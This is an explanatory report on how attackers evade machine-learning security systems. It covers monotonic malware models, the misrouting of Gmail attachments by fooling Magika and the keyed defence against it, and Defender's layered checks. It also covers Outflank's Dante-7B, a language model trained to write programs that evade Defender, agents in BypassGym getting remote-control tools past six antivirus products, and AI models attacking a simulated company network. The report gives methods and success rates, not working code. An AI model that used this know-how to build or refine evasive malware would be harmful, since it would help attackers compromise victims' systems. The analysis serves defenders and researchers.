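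Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed the technique for detecting malware in 2018, and Microsoft began using it in its cloud service late that year. Microsoft's monotonic models also ignore digital signatures from trusted certificate authorities, which some criminals obtain by posing as legitimate businesses. They detect less malware overall than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. One of the three monotonic models was alone in blocking malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

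Microsoft called its monotonic models key to preventing attacks like Skylight's, but published no test of them on the altered files. Microsoft combines the scores of all its models with another layer of machine learning. If that layer lets a low score from an ordinary model offset a high score from a monotonic one, added content could still lower the final score. Microsoft didn't explain in its account whether the combination is monotonic too.

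Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that the guarantee holds if the attacker's changes never lower a feature's value and a higher value never lowers the malice score. The first condition fails for features that measure proportions. If a model treats a high proportion of some byte as suspicious, an attacker can lower that proportion by adding other bytes, even if the model has no negative weights. Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any detector fully robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably processed features.

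Banning negative weights has a mixed record in neural networks. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported much better robustness with little loss of accuracy. But *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which appended data still evaded a version of MalConv with no negative weights. In the 2019 competition, the winner got all 50 files past a similar variant. Entrants could also hide one program inside another, which conceals the original evidence as well as adding new content.

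The main drawback of a monotonic model is that it can't use evidence that a file is harmless. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro measured the effect of this in *More Is Never Less* (2026), using Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They trained ordinary and monotonic versions of several detectors, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and attacked them by adding code from harmless apps. The table uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

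| Detector | Ordinary version, no attack | Monotonic version, with or without attack | Detected malware that evaded the ordinary version after a white-box attack | Ordinary version when attackers altered all malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 17.4 |
| MalSets, the new design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 36.7 |

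None of the attacks got any detected malware past a monotonic version. Making MalSets monotonic lowers its score by about 20%, compared with 23% to 65% for the older designs, partly because MalSets keeps only the strongest evidence on each internal measure instead of adding it all up. It can also use features that did not exist when the team trained it.

The last column shows how much retraining can do without a guarantee. The ordinary version of the new design was retrained on the altered apps that analysts had labelled, and it scored close to MalSets. But when the attackers also altered their apps until the detector's confidence was too high for the apps to be sent to an analyst, the ordinary version's score fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

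These results cover only attacks that add content. Herzog and colleagues say that removing malicious features without breaking the malware is an open problem. MalGuise, which rearranges existing code, got most of its files past Microsoft's product, but nobody has published how Microsoft's monotonic models scored those files.

A monotonic model would have prevented the game's text from making Mimikatz look safer, provided that the text didn't dilute any other feature. But it would also have made it harder for Cylance to stop false alarms on the game itself. The company could have allowed the game by its exact fingerprint instead, but it would have had to add a new fingerprint whenever the developer released a new version.

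## Gmail's attachment scanning

Fooling Cylance's model worked because the model's verdict overrode other checks. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, and to help choose which scanner examines the file. Magika does not judge whether the file is malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by a team from Google and Google DeepMind, investigates what an attacker gains by making Magika misidentify a file's type.

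### Why Gmail identifies the type first

Bursztein, one of the study's authors, says in *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* that Gmail handles more than 300 billion attachments a week, or about half a million a second. Gmail first runs a fast check for signatures. If the check finds nothing, Gmail identifies the file's type, partly with Magika, and sends the file to one or more scanners that specialise in that type. A decision engine combines the scanners' results, and Gmail runs some files in a sandbox when it needs more evidence.

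Specialised scanners detect more because they can take a file apart. The one for Office documents extracts macros, small programs stored in the document, and analyses their code. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that such scanners need too much computation to run on every file. Magika takes 5.77 milliseconds of one processor's time per file, so half a million files a second would keep about 2,900 processors busy. A specialised scanner that took one second per file would need half a million processors to handle the same files, and each further scanner would need as many again.

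Magika is fast because it reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. A neural network turns these bytes into a probability for each of 113 file types. Magika names the most probable type if its probability exceeds that type's threshold, and otherwise gives a generic answer such as "unknown".

Google's *Magika* (2024), the announcement of the model's public release, reports that Magika identified file types 50% more accurately than Google's earlier handwritten rules. It let Google examine 11% more files with its specialised document scanners and cut the share of unidentified files to 3%. The 2025 study gives the accuracy gain as 12%, which matches Magika's lead over the best rival tool in the benchmark by Fratantonio and colleagues. They also estimate that several million files a day reach the Office scanners only because of Magika.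 The older tools were easy to confuse, even by accident. One of the most widely used tools recognised a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around its equals sign.

### How a wrong type helps the attacker

Suppose the fake invoice is a malicious PDF. If Magika identifies it as a Windows program, Gmail may send it to a scanner that looks for features a PDF doesn't have. The PDF scanner may be excellent, but the attacker never has to fool it. The share of malicious files that get past the scanners is

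*P(wrong route) × P(wrong scanner misses) + P(right route) × P(right scanner misses)*

For example, suppose the right scanner misses 5% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 90%. If Magika sends 1% of unaltered files to the wrong scanner, 5.9% of the malware gets through. If an attack causes 90% to go to the wrong scanner, 81.5% gets through, although neither scanner has become any worse.

Fooling Magika does less damage if other scanners examine the file regardless of where Magika sends it. According to Bursztein, of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected in 2021, the specialised document scanner alone caught 36%, other scanners alone caught 12%, and both caught 52%. If attackers had kept every document away from the specialised scanner, Gmail would have lost 36% of these detections. It might have lost more, because some of the other scanners may also depend on the file's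 type. The percentages leave out documents that every scanner missed.

Gmail's dependence on this scanner seems to have grown quickly. PortSwigger's *Detection rate of adversarial attacks rises by 150%* reports that the scanner increased detections of Office documents with malicious scripts by 10% soon after its launch in 2019. The 2021 figures, calculated the same way, give an increase of about 56%.

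Routing was a weak point long before it involved machine learning. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 antivirus scanners with simple viruses that the scanners could already detect. They changed only the information that describes a file's type and structure, not the malicious code. Every scanner missed some of the altered files, because it either misidentified the type or read the structure differently from the program that would open the file. Three of their 45 attacks also got past the scanner that Gmail used at the time.

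Criminals and spies exploit the same weakness. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched reports of real attacks for polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. They found 15 attacks that relied on polyglots, including some by a North Korean group and by the criminals behind a widespread banking trojan. In an earlier test that they cite, four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. Koch and colleagues suspect that the products identified the files as images and never analysed the Java part. Magika assigns only one type to each file, and Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that polyglots are a problem for it too.

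### Two tests of Magika alone

The team tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types. For each file, they calculated which bytes most influenced Magika's answer and changed them until the answer was wrong.

In the first test, the altered files didn't have to stay usable. Magika misidentified 90% of them after five bytes were changed, and more than half after fewer than three. Magika reads only a small part of a file of several megabytes, so five bytes are about 0.3% of its input. That proportion is similar to the changes made in other attacks on neural networks.

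The second test allowed changes only where they don't affect how a file works, such as in comments, because an altered PDF that no longer opens is useless to an attacker. It covered seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. The attack succeeded on 90% of files with at most 13 changed bytes, and on all of them with more changes. Word and Excel files needed the most changes. The team used the same 1,130 files throughout the study, so this test apparently covered only about 70 of them, ten per format.

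Both percentages are shares of files that were probably harmless, not of malware. Fratantonio and colleagues took files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from VirusTotal, where they chose only files that no antivirus engine had flagged. The lack of malware matters little for a model that only identifies file types, but it means the tests couldn't show how much malware would have got past a scanner. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones the team checked to confirm that malicious functions still worked.

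The number of changed bytes is mainly useful for comparing defences. It is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because nobody inspects an attachment's bytes by eye and the team found that most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes.

The attack was easy to develop because Google had published Magika's code and trained network in February 2024 for other projects to use, and Gmail was running the same version. The team confirmed the match by sending files through Gmail and checking that it behaved like the public model. An attacker could therefore have made a white-box attack, working out the changes on a private computer before sending Gmail anything. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that few deployed systems are this exposed.

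Fratantonio and colleagues at Google warned that attackers could use the public Magika model to find small changes that would cause it to misclassify a file, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted Magika anyway, alongside its older file-type checks, because it was better at identifying many of the file types that matter most for security.

### One PDF through Gmail

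To test whether a wrong file type could get malware delivered, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They had the Gmail team's permission for the test.

The attack required more than misleading Magika. The team chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that signatures wouldn't stop it, and altered it to mislead traditional type-identification tools. They also removed its extension, because Gmail appeared to send any malicious PDF whose name ended in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's classification.

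Gmail blocks many other files because of their extensions. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists more than 50 forbidden extensions, including .exe for Windows programs and .js for JavaScript, and the ban also applies inside ZIP files. JavaScript was one of the seven formats on which the attack on Magika always succeeded, but Gmail would still block a file with a .js extension. Magika also helps Gmail enforce the ban on programs with misleading names, so a misclassification could in principle let a forbidden program through as well as misroute it. The team does not report testing this on Gmail.

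The 90% is therefore not a success rate against Gmail. To measure that rate, the team would have needed to send a representative set of malicious files and count how many Gmail delivered. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%. That calculation also assumes the PDF was chosen at random, but the team picked one that suited the demonstration.

The experiment also lacks a published control. The team writes that, without the changes, Gmail would have sent the file to the correct scanner and detected it. But they don't report the result of sending this PDF with only its extension removed. Since popular scanners already missed it, Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. The delivery shows that a malicious file could get through this way, but it is weaker evidence that the file got through because it went to the wrong scanner.

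The recipient still has to open the file, and the missing extension makes that harder. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the PDF opened normally because Ubuntu identified it from its contents. Windows usually relies on the extension, so an attacker would probably have to persuade the recipient to rename the file. An accountant might well do that for a familiar supplier, but the extra step is another point at which the attack could fail. The team acknowledges that the missing extension may make the attack less effective in practice.

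According to Google's *Anti-virus scanning attachments*, Gmail also blocks the download of an attachment if it finds a virus after the message has reached the inbox. A new signature could let Gmail detect the PDF at that point, but a second scan that repeated the same wrong routing would probably miss it.

### Making Gmail's model different from the public one

The obvious remedy was for Gmail to stop running the published model. The team tested several ways to replace it, assuming an attacker who knows the design and training method and can collect similar data and train substitute models. Without a copy of the deployed model, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack. The table gives the share of files whose type the deployed model misidentified.

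| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered files | Success of transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | Little changed | 35% at 10 changed bytes with one substitute, close to the white-box rate with many |
| Read bytes from secret positions | Little changed | Above 90% with enough substitutes |
| Train on attacked files | Falls from 99% to 97%, or below 90% with stronger attacks in training | Near 100% once the attacker changes more bytes than the training covered |
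| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | Little changed | 20% at 50 changed bytes with 512 substitutes |

Retraining helps at first because two models with the same design learn slightly different patterns, so a change that fools one often relies on a peculiarity of that model. But an attacker who looks for changes that fool many substitute models at once will tend to find weaknesses that all such models share, including the one in Gmail. Giving the deployed model a different internal design made it even harder for attacks to transfer, but attackers could again improve their results by training a variety of substitutes.

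The second defence shifts the positions where the model reads a file by up to a few hundred bytes. Because the number of plausible positions is limited, the team could train up to 4,096 substitutes covering a wide range of them. An attacker could also send specially prepared files to the deployed model, use its outputs to narrow down the positions, and train fewer substitutes.

Adversarial training, or training on attacked files, is the standard way to make a model more robust. The team repeatedly altered files to mislead the public model and taught the private one their correct types. Allowing for ten changed bytes lowered accuracy by two percentage points. If the test accuracy applied to Gmail's real traffic of 300 billion attachments a week, the model would misidentify about 6 billion more files each week. Some of those files would be malware that missed the right scanner without any effort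 by its author. The team judged the loss of accuracy too great for so large a service, especially because attackers could train their substitute models the same way.

The team also tried the reverse, altering the public model. They retrained it to stay accurate but be sensitive to different changes than the private model was, so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the other. This hardly affected accuracy and stopped some attacks that relied only on the public model. But attackers who knew about the method could use it to train more substitute models, and their success rate rose again.

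### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The most effective defence is based on AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in several rounds. Gmail's version divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round to each, using a secret key. The model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes.

This works because the same block always produces the same scrambled block. If many PDFs begin with the same 16 bytes, the model can learn the scrambled form of those bytes as well as it could learn the original. A substitute model with a different key learns different patterns, so changes that make it misclassify a file seldom work on Gmail's model. There are also far more possible keys than possible choices of reading positions, too many for an attacker to cover with substitutes.

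Each additional round of scrambling makes the effects of small differences between similar files larger and less predictable, and the team found that more rounds significantly reduced the model's accuracy. Accuracy also fell when they used a form of AES in which each block depends on the blocks before it, so that a difference early in a file changes everything after it. A single round avoids most of this loss and adds less than a microsecond per file.

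The 20% in the table, like the 90%, measures only how often the model gets the type wrong. Some of those errors may not be due to the attacker's substitutes, because large random changes also cause errors. The defence now runs in Gmail, and the team states that none of the study's attacks still works there, but gives no figures from a repeat of the Gmail demonstration.

The keyed model relies less on secrecy than Facebook's defences do. The team tested it against an attacker who knows everything except the key and the trained model. If the key leaked, Google could replace it, but would have to retrain the model on bytes scrambled with the new key. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one computer, so retraining would be inconvenient but feasible.

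### What the key doesn't stop

An attacker who stole both the key and the model could again make a white-box attack. One with a large budget could send many variants to Gmail and learn from the responses. Gmail gives such an attacker more feedback than Facebook gives a spammer, since it notifies the sender when it rejects a message for containing a known virus. But the sender doesn't learn which type the model assigned, and a rejection may have come from a different layer. The team also doesn't rule out that attacks developed on unrelated models might transfer.

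The key does not help with polyglots, because naming either of a polyglot's formats is correct but incomplete. Koch and colleagues recommend detecting such files before routing and either isolating them or sending them to a scanner for each format. Their detector scored 99.2% on a measure that combines missed polyglots with false alarms, compared with 93.3% for the best of five existing tools. They built their test files to imitate the polyglots in real attacks, so the detector may do worse on other combinations of formats.

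Sending doubtful files to several scanners would also reduce the benefit of misleading Magika, because the attacker might then have to fool the PDF scanner too. But Gmail would need a way to decide which files are doubtful. Magika left 3% of Google's files unidentified, which is several billion a week, and running every scanner on all of them would undo much of the saving. If Magika misidentified a file with high confidence, the extra scans wouldn't run. Gmail could use disagreement between its type checks as a warning, but the PDF in the demonstration had misled the older checks as well as Magika. The file's missing extension might have been a better clue, if few legitimate attachments lack one.

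Google has continued to develop the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a version that recognises more than 200 types and runs on a new, faster engine, but doesn't mention resistance to attacks. *MimeLens* (2026), which studies how to identify file types from fragments, used version 1.1 for comparison and describes Magika as still reading the beginning, middle and end of a file. In mid-2026, the project's public page, Google's *Magika*, still listed Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing among the services that use it for routing, but didn't mention the key.

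These updates show little about how well Gmail now resists attacks, because Gmail no longer runs the public model. An attacker can't use version 1.1 to prepare a reliable attack on Gmail, and outside researchers can't use it to check the 20% figure.

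## Microsoft Defender and a language model trained against the whole product

Google could protect Gmail by changing one model, because the attack depended on having a copy of that model. Copying Microsoft Defender would be much harder, since it combines dozens of models with rules, a sandbox and data from other customers. In 2025 the security company Outflank trained a language model to write programs that Defender would not flag, using alerts from Defender itself as feedback rather than a copy.

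### Defender's layers

Microsoft sells several products under the Defender name. Defender Antivirus comes with Windows and blocks malware. Defender for Endpoint is a business product that adds EDR.

According to Microsoft, Defender Antivirus first checks a file locally. Small models, some of them specialised for Windows programs, Office macros or PDFs, classify the file within milliseconds. Rules written by experts detect known characteristics of malware, and an emulator unpacks disguised code and examines what it would do. Once a program is running, other components scan its memory and monitor its behaviour.

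If the local checks leave doubt about a file, Defender consults Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes this as relatively rare. The computer sends a description of the file, and larger models classify it using information that no single computer has, such as the file's reputation across Microsoft's customers. Some of these models are monotonic, which means that adding content to a file can't make them rate it as less suspicious.

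In even rarer cases, Defender uploads the file itself to the cloud service. Neural networks analyze its full contents, and a sandbox can run it and observe its behavior. Defender can briefly stop the file from opening while it waits for the verdict. Microsoft warns that if an administrator turns cloud protection off, only the local models and similar functions remain.

### Which layer stopped Emotet

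Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how these layers handled one attack. At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a new version of Emotet, a family of banking malware, reached a customer in North Carolina. Over the next 30 minutes, the campaign targeted more than a thousand people. A local model flagged the file from the sequence of instructions it ran in the emulator. The computer then sent a description to the cloud, where about 30 models ran in parallel. At least nine of them classified the file as malware, and the cloud service signaled the computer to block it.

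That first block did not involve the sandbox or the neural networks that read whole files. Microsoft received a copy of the file less than a minute after the first encounter, and those networks then identified it as Emotet.

Altering the file to fool one or two of the cloud models would probably still have failed, because at least seven others detected it. Fooling the local model might have been more effective. According to Microsoft, a high score from that model triggers the query to the cloud. A file it rated harmless might never have reached the nine cloud models, unless another local check had flagged it.

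The Bad Rabbit ransomware of 2017 got further, because the real-time checks did not block it and the decision depended on the sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), a neural network used the sandbox results to classify the file as malware with 90.7% confidence, which was enough for the cloud to start blocking it. Nine customers encountered the file before the block protected the tenth, 14 minutes after the first encounter. An attacker with only one target would probably have succeeded by then.

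Behaviour monitoring can also act too late. It detected the Dofoil outbreak of March 2018, but Luis Corrons of PandaLabs, part of a rival antivirus company, told SecurityWeek that thousands of computers protected by Microsoft had already been infected. He thought it would have been better to prevent the infections.

### Testing in private

Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who worked on Defender at Microsoft, compared local and cloud models at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. Local models work offline, but attackers can test one file after another against them without Microsoft noticing. Skylight Cyber did this to Cylance the following year. To test a cloud model, an attacker has to send something to Microsoft, which gives the company a chance to respond.

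That chance depends on Microsoft recognising the test. The cloud service was handling about 2.3 billion queries a day, and a careful attacker's queries might look much like everybody else's. In one case, attackers guessed which features mattered most to the models and sent fake traffic to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate. The team noticed because the share of traffic that its models couldn't classify had risen. It then filtered the fake traffic out of the training data and added models that used other features.

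Combining many models also makes the verdict depend less on any one of them. In one of the talk's examples, three cloud models gave a file a 6% to 8% probability of being malware. A fourth, built on features that human researchers chose, gave it 99%. The model that combined the scores reached 91%, high enough for a malware verdict. In another test, the team added ten classifiers that produced random scores. The share of malware detected fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, while false alarms rose from 0.87% to 0.91%.

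These results show that Defender can tolerate a few bad scores. They are weaker evidence of how it handles an attack that changes the whole program, because a new program can lower many scores at once.

Chester (2026) reports in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* that AI models have since made it much easier to read the rules and models that closed security products store locally on a computer. He adds that these provide only a fraction of such a product's benefit, because vendors also analyse data remotely.

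### Outflank's experiment

Outflank sells tools for simulated attacks, which companies commission to test their defences. Its *Training Specialist Models* (August 2025) describes how Outflank researcher Kyle Avery trained Dante-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Dante-7B is about a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek R1, one of the large models Avery compared it with.

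The model's task was to write a small Windows program that would start a commercial remote-control tool without alerting Defender for Endpoint. Programs that worked scored higher if they caused fewer and less serious alerts. Training didn't require information about which layer had raised an alert, and Avery wrote no examples for the model to imitate.

The same product served as the final test. Outflank measured how often the model's programs passed each of four increasingly strict requirements:

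| Requirement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The program compiles | The model has written valid code |
| It contacts the attacker's server from a computer without security software | The program works |
| It causes no medium or high alert in Defender for Endpoint | Defender may have noticed something, but rated it as minor |
| It causes no alert at all | The program has completely evaded detection |

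Just over 8% of attempts met the last requirement. The general-purpose models that Avery tested did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, was nearly as good as Dante-7B at writing programs that compiled, but fell well behind on the later requirements.

The 8% appears to be a share of all the programs the model wrote, including those that didn't work, so the rate among working programs would be higher. If half of the programs had worked, about 16% of those would have evaded Defender. The 8% figure depends on both how often the model writes a working program and how often Defender misses it, so it isn't directly comparable with evasion rates for altered malware, which usually starts as a working file.

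Outside researchers have not matched the result. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) compared Dante-7B with its own system, and only 14 of Dante-7B's 300 attempts (4.7%) compiled. A program that doesn't compile can't evade anything, so the model must have performed much worse in these tests than in Outflank's, perhaps because the researchers used it differently.

The experiment was cheap, with a computing cost of about $1,350 according to Avery's conference slides, also titled *Training Specialist Models*. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* mentions three months of training, but the computing took less than three days, so the longer period probably covers the whole project.

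### What eight tries add

Outflank also had the model write eight programs for each request, and reports that performance "improved substantially". If every try had an independent 8% chance, the formula for repeated tries would give

*1 − (1 − 0.08)⁸ ≈ 0.49*

or about 49%. But the requests asked for different kinds of program, and some were probably harder than others. Suppose that half of them were impossible for the model and the other half succeeded 16% of the time. The average would still be 8%, but eight tries would succeed on only 38% of requests. If one request in ten succeeded 80% of the time and the rest never did, eight tries would raise the rate only from 8% to 10%.

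Eight tries therefore succeed on at most 49% of requests if the average success rate per try is 8% and the tries at any one request are independent. The gain depends on how evenly the successes are spread over the requests. Outflank's description rules out a case as extreme as the last one, in which extra tries barely help.

### What 8% means to an attacker

An attacker with a copy of Defender for Endpoint can run every program on their own machines first. At an 8% success rate, they need to generate 12 or 13 programs on average to get one that causes no alert. Each program costs a fraction of a cent to write and takes a few minutes to test. The alerts from the failures go to the attacker's own account, and the victim encounters only the program that passed.

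For this attacker, the 8% measures how much work it takes to produce a program that evades Defender. The program's chance of success against the victim depends on how closely the victim's Defender resembles the attacker's. The victim may have stricter settings, or Microsoft may have updated its models since the test. If the two copies match, a program that evaded the attacker's will probably evade the victim's.

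An attacker who has to experiment on the victim's computer is much worse off. The first program has an 8% chance of working without raising an alert. Most of the others would either fail or raise an alert, and a single alert might be enough for the company to disconnect the machine. One program in eight might work without raising an alert, but that hardly helps if earlier ones have already alerted an analyst.

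The diagram in Avery's slides includes the product's cloud service, so Outflank's tests were not completely private. The training produced about 3,200 programs, and Outflank ran the working ones on machines with Defender. Microsoft could in principle have noticed a stream of similar programs from one customer and responded, as the 2018 talk suggests. Outflank doesn't mention a response, and the model was still improving when Avery stopped the training to save money.

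The experiment also ended early in the attack, once each program had started and contacted the attacker's server. The criminal with the fake invoice would still have to find the company's shared files, obtain permission to change them and encrypt them. Microsoft lists cloud models that look for suspicious behaviour throughout an attack, including when an intruder moves to other computers or copies data out. Many of these models would have had little to detect in Outflank's test. If an attack needed five further steps, each with a 90% chance of causing no alert given that the earlier ones had caused none, only 59% of the programs that started without an alert would lead to an attack that caused none.

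Outflank's test also had no analyst watching, and nothing outside the computer was checking its network traffic. Microsoft recommends testing Defender once without analysts, to see what the software can do alone, and once with them. The "no medium or high alert" result is relevant to companies whose analysts ignore minor alerts, while "no alert" is the safer measure for an attacker who doesn't know how closely anyone is watching.

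### AI agents against six products

By late 2026, small general-purpose models could do similar work without special training. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five inexpensive models could get three standard remote-control programs past six security products, for a total of 90 combinations. In each, the model worked as an agent that could write a program, test it on an unprotected computer, and then submit it to the product. It had up to ten rounds, with feedback after each on which checks it had failed.

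The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs (79%), and 58 of those successes needed only one test against the product. The table also shows how many of the three standard programs ran without help from an agent, and how many of the successful programs still worked one to four weeks later.

| Product | Standard programs that ran unaided | Successful agent runs | Programs that still worked later |
|---|---|---|---|
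| Windows Defender Antivirus | 0 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trend Micro | 2 of 3 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Kaspersky | 0 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| Elastic | 0 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Sophos | 0 of 3 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Bitdefender | 1 of 3 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

The 8% and 100% evasion rates for Defender, reported a year apart, are not comparable. Outflank's 8% is a rate per program, whereas Yuan and colleagues allowed several programs in each run. They also tested Defender Antivirus, not Defender for Endpoint, and ignored alerts. A program passed if it kept running for the length of the test, obeyed a command and transferred files, even if Defender had raised an alert. Whether alerts should count depends on whether the attacker can finish before anybody reads them.

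Some of the 71 successes also required no evasion. Three combinations of program and product worked without an agent, and they account for 15 of the runs and 10 of the successes. Excluding them hardly changes the overall success rate, which becomes 81% (61 of 75). In one of the three, Bitdefender let a standard program run, yet three of the models failed to get their own versions past Bitdefender in ten rounds each. Their attempts to hide the program may have made it more suspicious.

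The study also tested how much repeated tries help, using two of the models. Each succeeded in 14 of 18 runs, both with a single submission to the product and with up to ten rounds in which it was told only whether it had passed or failed. The failures were concentrated in difficult combinations of program and product. For instance, all five models failed to get one of the standard programs past Bitdefender. If every try had instead had an independent 78% chance of success, two tries would have raised the success rate to about 95%.

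Knowing which checks had failed raised the models' successes to 15 and 17 of 18. With so few runs, gains of one and three could be due to chance, but they fit the idea behind Facebook's hidden responses. The models also depended on a supplied collection of published techniques. Without it, their successes fell from 15 to 9 and from 17 to 13.

The last column of the table is relevant to Microsoft's argument about private testing. Yuan and colleagues gave each product 24 hours to update, then repeated the tests to find out whether the vendors' cloud services would eventually recognise the programs. Of the 71 programs, 62 still worked. Some of the nine failures may not have been detections, since four of the programs kept running but did not contact the attacker's server. A vendor would probably respond faster to a program that had infected a thousand customers. But an attacker with one target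 could apparently test a program and still have weeks to use it against most of these products.

### A simulated company without defenders

Larger models can carry out much more of an attack. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. The models had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the most protected part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs.

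These percentages do not measure evasion of a defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), automated protection ran on the computers, but neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents, so an alert had no consequences for the models beyond what the software blocked automatically. A misconfigured router also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials.

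Zero Energy was still a harder test than its predecessors because it added defensive tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the earlier simulations as lacking such tools, active defenders and any penalty for causing alerts. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

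Such a team might matter a lot because the attacks were slow. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. In either case, an analyst who noticed an alert in the first hour would have had at least 14 hours to disconnect the affected computers.

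## Phishing pages, commercial detectors and the people who see them

A phishing page has to fool a person, which the models in AISI's simulated network never had to do. It steals a password or card number only when somebody types one in. It usually imitates a well-known brand's login page, and people reach it from an email or text message. Security companies use machine learning to recognise these pages, and browsers warn people about known ones. The attack still works on anyone who arrives before the warning and trusts the page.

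### Pages that a commercial detector doubted

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading security company whether attackers altered pages to mislead its phishing detector. The detector combines several image models that do separate tasks, such as recognising logos, comparing a page's appearance with that of other sites and finding the forms where visitors enter their details. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to analysts.

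The team concentrated on the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked deliberately evasive. The detector had marked the rest of those 4,600 as uncertain for other reasons, such as a new brand logo that was missing from the training data.

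The evasive pages used simple tricks. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 of them, the logo was blurred on 23 and images were cropped on 20. The name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13, and 6 of these pages lacked both. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the attackers had calculated a model's weaknesses, though they accept that only the attackers could confirm this.

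These 100 pages received doubtful scores from the detector, which still flagged them for review. The sample can't provide an evasion rate because it leaves out any evasive pages that the detector confidently blocked and any that it confidently allowed, which would be the attackers' real successes. About 2% of the doubtful pages reviewed looked evasive, and fewer than one page in twenty was doubtful. How much a doubtful score helps an attacker depends on whether people can open the page while it waits for an analyst.

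### A contest without visitors

Contestants in a 2021 phishing competition, which Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed, had a much easier task than real phishers. They received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter it without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They could see the probability of phishing that each of seven detectors assigned to an altered page, and the page evaded a detector if that probability was below 10%. Contestants could submit as many versions as they liked, but their ranking also depended on the number of queries.

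Four teams beat all seven detectors on all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 320, two scientists from Kaspersky, won. They had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their approach when they saw how few the leading team had used. They made their final submission on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished by day 12, while the fourth team probably automated most of its work. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much skill or time an attack takes.

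The perfect scores are component evasion rates. The pages had no web addresses, so no blocklist or reputation system could act on them, and nobody tried to steal a password with them. A phisher facing the commercial detector wouldn't see its scores. To learn its verdict, they would have to subscribe to the product, open their own page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

The contest's rule about appearance also made the attacks hard to compare with those on the commercial detector. A change invisible in a browser loses the attacker no victims, but it would probably do little against models that examine a picture of the page. To fool those models, the attacker has to change something visitors can also see.

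### What visitors notice

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether people notice such changes. They showed each of 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 pages covering 15 well-known brands, of which seven were genuine and eight were phishing. Half of the participants saw unaltered phishing pages. The other half saw four that the researchers had altered to fool their own detector and four of the evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

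The researchers' detector used features of a page's code and caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages. They got past it with four kinds of change: typing errors in the text, small images at the bottom of the page, a new background image, and a password box that showed the password as the visitor typed it.

The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how much an alteration must improve a page's chance of getting past the detectors before the attacker gains any victims from it.

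| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Participants fooled | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | 49% | – |
| New background, extra images or visible password | 50% to 56% | 44% to 50% | At most 1.1 times |
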